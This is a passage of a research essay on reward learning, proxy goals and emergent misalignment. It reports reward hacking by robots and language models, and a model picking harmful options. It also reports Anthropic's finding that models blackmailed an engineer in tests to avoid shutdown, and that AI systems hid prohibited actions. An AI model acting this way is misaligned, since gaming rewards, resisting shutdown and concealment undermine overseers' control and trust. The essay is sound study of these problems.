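| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the failures were not due to poor training of the robots. In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed has nothing to do with reaching a target, but fast movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The reward model therefore learned to add a small bonus for speed, and the robot moved fast enough for that bonus to outweigh everything else.

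The feeding robot made a subtler mistake, moving the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head because of what its reward model had learned. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer. The reward model therefore learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a relevant feature, so knowing which features matter would not have been enough to prevent this.

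In the traveller's case, the assistant's error did no harm until a new route came up. Training a robot on a learned reward pushes it toward such cases, because behaviour that the reward model overrates gets the highest scores. High accuracy on comparisons from the old data does not prevent this. Tien and colleagues found that models with 99.5% accuracy sometimes led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Penalizing the robot for straying from the training data made the problem worse, because the penalty gave it another score to exploit.

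Their other experiments show what knowledge would have helped. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds made the reaching robot much more successful. It did not help the feeding robot, whose main problem was a relevant feature used in the wrong way. Adding more data or using a larger reward model did not fix the scratching robot's failure, but adding an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance drastically. The reward model already had all the measurements needed to compute this, but it did not learn to combine them.

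When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward without the same information succeeded 99% of the time, so the food's position was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

Mistakes in the simulated preferences also made the robots perform worse. This is compatible with the result by Skalse and colleagues that a chooser who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward, because their result assumes unlimited data and the correct choice model. With limited data, a mistaken comparison can just as easily be evidence for an irrelevant feature.

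### Does inductive bias only break ties?

Lemma 1 suggests that reward eliminates every goal that earns less than the maximum during training, and that inductive bias determines which of the remaining goals the agent learns. One of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained is a counterexample. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five-square region in the top right corner, so the agent still had to find the cheese after reaching the corner to earn the reward. If maximizing reward came strictly first, the agent should have learned the goal "go to the cheese" rather than "go to the corner", and it should go to the cheese wherever it is.

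Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested this agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the path to it branched off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. In many of the others, it headed for the corner instead.

A defender of the simple picture could reply that training did leave more than one candidate goal open, but that the candidates were not all single, simple goals. An agent that heads for the top right, and goes to the cheese once it is close, finds the cheese in every training maze. At worst, it takes a few more steps than an agent that goes straight to the cheese. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, ten extra steps reduce the reward by only about 1%.

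However, a difference of 1% is not a tie, so a strict tie-breaker would not apply. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large. It is more accurate to treat inductive bias and reward like the prior and likelihood in a Bayesian calculation, where a learner can keep a hypothesis that fits slightly worse if its prior favours that hypothesis strongly enough. This may also explain why so few random coins were enough in CoinRun. An agent that runs to the right gets no reward in a level where it misses the coin, while an agent that heads for the corner of the maze makes only a short detour.

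The comparison with Bayesian learning is only approximate, because what a network learns first can affect what it learns later. In Brown and Young's model, training stops changing an agent's values once the goal object is valuable enough, whichever feature makes it valuable. If the agent already reaches the cheese nearly every time by relying on location, learning to recognize cheese at a distance would add little reward.

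The objection weakens Lemma 1 as a description of how trained agents get their goals, but it does not make the underlying problem less serious. If bias can outweigh a small loss of reward, a few training situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal may not be enough to remove the proxy. In that case, designers cannot assume that an agent has the intended goal just because every simple alternative would have earned less reward.

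### Is "goal" the right description?

The maze agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so neither goal describes it well. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals, depending on the context. They predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, the latter measured both in steps and in a straight line. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents generally pursue a mixture of goals, but that their choice between them is often inexplicable.

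One could still describe such an agent with a single reward function that gives points for both the cheese and the corner. If later rewards count for less, the agent would prefer whichever is closer. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choices even when they controlled for the number of steps. Cheese on the other side of a wall can look close but take many steps to reach, so a planner that knows the maze has no reason to use straight-line distance. The agent seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

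The inside of the network gives further evidence. One layer has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze, and Mini and colleagues identified 11 that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the numbers came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single number in one of these channels often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

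The researchers could also influence the two tendencies separately. One change to the network made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, another made it more likely to go to the corner, and making both changes at once had both effects. This is what we would expect if different parts of the network drive the two behaviours. The control was far from complete, however. The opposite changes had no such effect, and the agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

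Parts of a single trained system can learn different goals. The agents in these experiments had an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right from a critic that had learned to value something closer to reaching the wall, although the designers had not rewarded either behavior.

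Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent has a goal. It compares the hypothesis that the agent is trying to reach some goal with the hypothesis that it is following a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. If the first hypothesis makes the agent's path more probable, the agent counts as goal-directed. On artificial paths in a simple grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random. But the possible goals in this test were single squares, so it cannot show whether a mixture of goals would describe an agent better.

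The word "goal" is still useful when it predicts what an agent will do in new situations. It came close to doing this for Brown and Young's agents, because one score per object predicted about 90% of their choices, although averaging over 100 random mazes hides any effect of distance. A description of the maze agent has to include which features matter and when. The same could be true of a booking assistant that looks for low fares when a website lists prices first and for direct trains when it lists routes first. Describing the assistant as wanting cheap trips would predict its bookings on the first kind of website but not on the second.

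## Priors that language models bring to preference learning

Anyone building a booking assistant today would probably start from a language model. Unlike the maze agents, a language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text describes millions of travellers, salespeople and fictional robots, so the model picks up a good deal about which values and behaviours go together. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

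Suppose someone fine-tunes an assistant on conversations in which it hides cancellation fees from travellers. Those conversations fit a character who cheats people generally, but also one who is honest about everything except cancellation fees. General cheats are far more common in novels and news reports. If the prior favours the general cheat by 100 to 1, and both characters would always hide the fee, the odds stay at 100 to 1 however many conversations the assistant sees. But if the general cheat would hide the fee only half the time, seven conversations would make the otherwise honest character more probable. Whether a broad generalization persists through thousands of examples therefore depends on how well it and the narrow one fit those examples, as well as on the strength of the prior.

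### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Something like the general cheat appears in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area leads it to give stereotypically "evil" answers to unrelated questions. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this.

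Models can also learn the narrow lesson. Soligo and colleagues got them to do so by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the model from changing its answers on other topics. It supplies evidence about how to behave on those topics, which the harmful examples lack.

They then compared the broad solution with the narrow one. Both correspond to directions in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and different fine-tuning runs that produced broad misalignment converged on the same direction. The broad solution had a lower loss (training error), and disturbances degraded it less. It also affected the model's behaviour more on the kind of text used in pretraining, which suggests that the pretrained network already relied on something similar.

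The lower loss makes it harder to attribute the broad solution to inductive bias, which is meant to be distinct from fit to the examples, because a better fit would by itself explain why training finds that solution. But an assistant that hid fees and was otherwise honest could in principle reproduce the training conversations just as well as one that cheated generally. The most likely reason for the difference in loss is that the broad solution is easier to reach from the pretrained network.

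Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for this. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model would settle on a different solution, but found no strong runs that had better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. They also used the activations that test questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked even with activations from the pretrained model, before any training to follow instructions, so fine-tuning probably did not create the misalignment from nothing.

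The evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is better than the evidence about how large those effects are or why they occur. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but calls the reason for the broad generalization contested. It also cites evidence that the measured amount changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score does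 not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### When the right answer is always A

Pretraining does not always steer a model toward a broad trait. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward, much as "reach the coin" and "run to the right" did in CoinRun. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

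Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on the same problems with shuffled options chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Meta's larger Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, compared with 82% when trained with shuffled options. Some of the larger Qwen models still solved the problems. Ability alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B could solve most of them.

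The order of training probably favoured the shortcut of choosing A. The models first answered with a single letter, then gave the letter followed by their reasoning, and only in the last stage reasoned before answering. Until then, they could not work through a problem in writing first, so choosing A was by far the easier way to earn the reward. Brown and Young's agents showed that what a network learns first can interfere with what it learns later, and the same may have happened here.

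Many of the models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway, so they had not simply lost the ability to do the maths. For Qwen2.5-3B, another language model used as a judge found this mismatch in 66% of the answers, but a simpler check of the last number in the reasoning found it in only 19%.

The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On a small set of questions about topics such as biology and formal logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the copy trained on shuffled options. When given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, 50 times in each order, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Someone who tested only the first order might have mistaken this learned rule about letters for emergent misalignment.

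Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some models recovered, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

### Reward models that start with different values

The robots' reward models learned proxies from the comparisons in their training data. Reward models for language assistants can also be biased before they are trained on any comparisons, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models.

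In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every item in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

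Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the rankings reflect something like values and not just how common the words are.

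The difference already exists in the language models underneath. To show this, Christian and colleagues used the fact that any two language models define an implicit reward function:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) )

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y to question x, and β is a positive scaling factor. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it does not affect how the answers rank. The whole expression is roughly the reward that would turn the first model into the second through standard training. For example, if Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gave it 40%, the logarithm would be log 4, and "Freedom" would score higher than any answer with the same probability under both models.

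The raw formula can give extreme scores to words that neither model would use, so the researchers weighted the scores by how likely the models were to use each word. When they scored words for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

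To test whether preference data removes the bias, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every comparison once. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000 comparisons. A Gemma and Llama pair from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that group's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

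A prior should matter most where the data are least informative, and comparisons of chatbot answers probably contain little direct evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. The experiments compare the reward models with each other, not with the people who supplied the preferences, so they don't show that either model is wrong. But the difference between the models can't come from the preference data, which were identical. A traveller might notice such a bias when an assistant chooses between recommending a flexible ticket and a cheaper one on a friend's train.

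### Learning one person's preferences from repeated choices

An assistant should rely less on its assumptions about people in general as it sees more of one person's choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using a task very close to the traveller's. Each flight had a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A simulated user gave each feature one of five weights, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones, and always chose the flight with the highest weighted total. This gives 625 possible users, or 624 without the one with no preferences.

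In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers measured its accuracy on 100 new sets of flights. For comparison, they built a Bayesian assistant that began by assigning equal probability to each of the 624 users and updated these probabilities after every choice.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
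|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on users' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. These language models are all much less capable than current ones, so their low scores before fine-tuning matter less than the differences between the training methods.

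According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption works badly for the simulated users, about 40% of whom prefer expensive flights. It worked much better for the 500 people Qiu and colleagues recruited to act as users. The models without fine-tuning were fairly accurate for these people after a single round, because most people want similar things from a flight. But the models did not improve over later rounds, so someone with unusual tastes would have kept getting recommendations suited to most people.

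The Bayesian assistant's recommendations were better training data than the correct answers, even though many of them were wrong in the early rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought educated guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty and update its beliefs. Suppose a user has just chosen a flight that is both direct and cheap. The user's next choice may depend on which of those two features mattered, and the evidence does not yet show which one did. A model trained on the correct answer therefore has to match a choice it cannot yet infer. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on its prior and the user's choices so far, so a model can learn to infer the guess from those choices.

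This skill carried over to other tasks. After fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations, Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on choosing hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. Shoppers' preferences, such as wanting a machine-washable shirt, have little to do with flights, so Gemma probably transferred a way of learning from choices rather than beliefs about what people like.

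Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Using probes, which are simple models that read information from a network's activations, the researchers could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. These beliefs were closer to the Bayesian assistant's in the model trained on its recommendations.

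They then calculated which flights each model should have recommended given its decoded beliefs. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations was about as accurate as its beliefs allowed. The model trained on correct answers had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Replacing its beliefs with the other model's made it more accurate, but still less accurate than the other model. It therefore had worse beliefs about the user and used them less effectively.

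### Changing what a model expects of an AI

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to prevent this in Claude. They attribute most of the problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no cases where the model used tools to act on its own. They argue that in such cases the model reverted to its pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

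They began with the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. They also made versions in which the assistant explained the ethical reasons for its decision. In another, quite different dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the tests after each type of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

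| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

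Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations, whereas training on the advice produced the best overall result in those audits. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the tests. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

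Ten thousand refusals fit the rule "act ethically", but they also fit the narrower rule "refuse when a scenario looks like this one". The advice dataset does not support the narrower rule, because its assistant never faces such a scenario. But changing the setting was not enough. As the last step in preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal in both datasets.

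Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior more directly. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, written in the style of pretraining text. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail and many were just about difficult conversations with users. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories showed characters with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these habits mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

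Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people and computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

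The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data generalize further than others, but they experimented mostly on older models with a limited set of tests, and they state that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also found a sign of the problem that Lindsey describes. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn a lot about a character called Claude without fully taking on that character.

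### Is a tendency toward a character an inductive bias?

By the definition used here, inductive biases include whatever, apart from the examples themselves, makes a fine-tuned model generalize to "cheat people" instead of "hide cancellation fees". They also include whatever makes a maze agent learn crosses more easily than diamonds. But researchers mostly use the term for simpler tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, and the same methods may not work for both kinds of bias.

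A network's preference for simple functions depends largely on its design and on how training adjusts it, whereas it learns to associate hiding fees with other dishonesty mostly from text, where people who do one often do the other. This association is closer to the overhypotheses that Kemp and colleagues' model learned from bags of marbles. Like them, it can change with further data, as the experiments with stories suggest. The network still needs tendencies like the preference for simple functions, because without any it would not have learned the association from text.

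Character traits are also much harder to vary and measure. Brown and Young could build a test object for every combination of shape and colour, and their model then predicted the behaviour of agents it had not been fitted to. Nobody can build a test case for every combination of honesty, kindness and caution, and different judges may disagree about whether an answer shows them. Simpler features can also look like traits. In two of the experiments above, part of an apparent change in character was due to the length of the responses or the letter of an option. Mishra and colleagues detected the effect of the letter by moving the harmful option without changing its wording, and a check like this would be worth making whenever someone claims that a model has acquired a trait.

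Soligo and colleagues' measures do not depend on what a solution is about, so they may help connect the two levels. Researchers could compare the loss and robustness of "choose A" and "solve the problem", as with broad and narrow misalignment, but they would need to have found both solutions first. The experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment had the harder task of thinking of the broad solution before anyone had seen a model learn it.

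## Telling a learner which features matter

The person a learner serves can supply part of its prior by saying which features matter, so the prior need not come only from pretraining or other people's choices. Many travellers could say at once that they care about directness and price. To state a full reward function, they would also have to know how many pounds they would pay to avoid a change of trains, and whether that sum is different late at night, which few people could say.

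Davies and Russell observed that even when an expert has a complete theory of a decision, it may be easier to ask which factors go into the decision than to extract the whole theory. They also saw knowing which factors matter as a natural early stage in understanding a subject. For example, people know that nationality nearly determines native language, though no theory comes close to predicting a language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the country.

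A list of factors is a determination, so the learner still needs examples to find out how the factors affect the person's preferences. Researchers, mostly in robotics, have tried several ways of getting such lists from people.

### Asking why as well as which

If an assistant shows a traveller two trips and asks which is better, the answer leaves open why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They wanted to learn how people like a car to drive, using a reward function that added up seven weighted features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Their model of the second answer is

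P(person names feature f) = exp(βc_f) / Σᵢ exp(βcᵢ)

where c_f is the feature's weight multiplied by how much the two options differ in it, and β measures how reliably people answer.

Suppose directness is worth 3 points to a traveller, every £10 saved is worth 1 point, departure time is the only other feature, and β is 1. The traveller compares a direct train with one that leaves at the same time but involves a change. If the train with a change costs £10 less, the traveller names directness with a probability of 84%. If it costs £50 less, the traveller names price with a probability of 88%. The traveller's weights are the same both times, so the learner has to take into account which pair of trains was compared.

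Ten students answered 20 questions of each type about their own taste in driving. In new situations, they then compared a car trained on their preferences alone with one trained on their preferences and reasons, and chose the second 74% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from collecting two answers per question instead of one, but the second question may also have made the first answer more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, β for the preferences was 1.6 without the extra question and 5.65 with it. At those values, a person would choose an option that is half a point better 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. Basu and colleagues suggest that when their algorithm also asks for reasons, it selects pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to compare. In simulations, letting people say "I don't know" when no feature stood out also helped.

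A stated reason should help most when two features always go together in the examples, as directness and price did on the traveller's old route. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) set up such a case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger".

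Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space that the network uses to represent behaviour. It then trains the network so that the part of the representation along this direction explains the preference, while the two options score about the same on everything else. After the researchers swapped the colours, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons judged about 60% of comparisons correctly in the picking task. With ReCouPLe the figure was about 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the training comparisons came with reasons. A simpler method that used all the same reasons, but only as an extra thing to predict, scored 62%. So a learner can be given the right information about which features matter and make little use of it. However, a program generated all the reasons, and real people will sometimes give wrong or incomplete ones.

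### Teaching a feature the learner lacks

These methods need a feature that matches what the person cares about, or at least a way of representing one. The assistant had none for the client who is afraid of tunnels. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for people to add missing features.

In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for "feature traces". For each trace, the person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature is absent. The robot assumes that every earlier position on the trace has more of the feature than every later one, so a trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in these experiments,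 supplies 741 comparisons. After about ten traces, a neural network has learned the feature, and the robot uses the original push to decide how much weight to give the feature. The client who is afraid of tunnels could do something similar by ordering a few routes from the most tunnels to the fewest.

The push shows whether the person wants the cup near the laptop or far from it, which the traces do not. Demonstrations of the whole task have to convey both the feature and the preference, which may be why they worked less well here. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward than those a network learned from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. This held even when 12 users new to the method gave the traces in a simulator and experts gave the demonstrations on a real arm, although experts also supplied the pushes. *Inducing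 Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach every feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them.

The 12 users all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who only senses that a trip would be unpleasant may not know what to trace, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract. The researchers also had to train each feature on positions alone or orientations alone, because a network that received both learned accidental correlations. They had therefore already supplied some knowledge of what was relevant.

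### Turning an instruction into a mask

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, get the relevant features from an ordinary instruction. Their robot carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. It describes each moment with 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. The method works as follows:

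1. A person demonstrates the task and gives an instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop".
2. If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes what the person meant.
3. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks are the mask, m.
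4. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the predicted reward changes. The sum of these changes is the masking loss.
5. The reward network learns to keep both the masking loss and its error on the demonstrations low.

In symbols, the masking loss for a state s is

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with noise in number j) − r(s) |

and training minimizes the error on the demonstrations plus λ times this loss, where λ sets how much the mask counts.

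For "stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps six numbers, three for the position of the hand and three for the position of the laptop. It encodes the determination that the reward depends only on these six numbers, so any two states that agree on them are equally good. The mask for "stay close to the laptop" would be identical. The network also receives the instruction, and it has to learn from the wording and the demonstrations whether being close to the laptop is good or bad.

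If the masking loss were zero everywhere, changing the other 13 numbers one after another would not affect the reward, and the determination would hold strictly. In practice, the demonstrations can outweigh the mask, so the mask works more like a default, and the method is less sensitive to mistakes in it. When the researchers instead set the irrelevant numbers to zero, the results were good with perfect masks but poor with the language model's masks.

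The simulated people wanted, avoided or ignored each of five features. If nobody ignores all five, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. Knowing exactly which two features someone cares about leaves only four possibilities. A method that received the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one with masks. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller on average with the language model's masks than without masks.

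The mistakes in the masks were of two kinds:

| Instruction | Share of the numbers marked relevant that really were | Share of the relevant numbers that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

Including an irrelevant number only means that the learner needs more examples, but leaving out a relevant one makes the determination false. Clearer instructions removed many of the irrelevant numbers but did not reduce the omissions.

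### Similarity judgments instead of a list

Some people cannot list the features they care about but can say which situations seem alike. A learner that judges similarity as people do might therefore generalize as they would want. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and asking a police officer for directions. People in the United States rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and difficulty. Others rated how similar the actions were to one another.

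The learner predicted the rating of an action from the ratings of similar actions, using similarity judgments from one of 20 language models. Representational alignment is the correlation between those judgments and people's. The learner first chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, receiving a rating after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. For nine of the ten scales, higher alignment was associated with better choices among the new actions, with correlations between 0.23 for enjoyability and 0.63 for morality. A learner that used people's own similarity judgments made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 steps among the new actions, compared with 438 for one that judged similarity by the length of the description.

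Difficulty was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what people find difficult varies so much. Another possible reason is that no measure of similarity suits every conclusion, as Davies argued with the example of the robin's legs and scratched beak. Two thefts can be equally wrong even if one is easy and the other nearly impossible. A single measure may have worked for most of the other scales because they overlap, since dishonest actions also tend to seem unfair and disloyal.

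The experiments with human ratings do not show that such learners need fewer examples, because every learner had the same 1,000 steps. Wynn and colleagues measured the speed of learning only in simulations, where they calculated the ideal similarities from the scores the learner had to discover, so a learner with those similarities already had much of the answer. When they let nine language models choose actions directly, the correlation between alignment and average rating was only 0.1, probably because these models rarely chose a bad action anyway. The ratings were also averages over 20 people, so we can't tell from them whether a shared sense of similarity helps a learner with someone whose values are unusual.

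### Features that count both ways

Most of the studies on naming and teaching features used true reward functions that add up features with fixed weights, so a feature counts the same way in every case. Moral particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, hold instead that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The pleasure an action would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure is not a reason for torture. Similarly, a traveller who dislikes changing trains may be glad to change in a town where a friend lives.

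Determination allows for this because it does not fix whether a feature counts for or against an option. When several features determine an answer together, the direction of one can also depend on the others. The traveller described earlier accepts direct trains only when they are expensive and trains with a change only when they are cheap, so directness counts in favour of an expensive trip and against a cheap one. Directness and price together determine her answers, but no fixed weights for the two reproduce them. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a method in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* that assumes the effects of features add up, and they acknowledge a related problem, which is that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having separate preferences about the size, colour or bounciness of balls.

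A true determination has to include everything that can reverse a feature's direction. For the change of trains, that includes whether the friend is at home and whether the two of them have quarrelled. A strict particularist expects this list never to end, and each addition makes it harder to find a past case that matches the new one. Suppose an assistant has 200 past answers, every feature has two values, and all kinds of trip are equally common. With three features, a new trip almost certainly has a match. With ten, the probability is about 18%, and with 20 it is about one in 5,000.

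If we keep adding features to the determining set, we end up with the complete natural description of a situation. Most moral philosophers, including many particularists, accept that this set determines the moral facts. They hold that no two situations can differ morally without also differing in some natural respect, such as what someone did or how much it hurt. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral facts on the natural facts. This determination justifies carrying a verdict over to any situation that matches in every natural respect, but no two real situations do, even if we ignore their dates and places. It therefore helps a learner no more than knowing that a booking's reference number determines whether the traveller accepted it.

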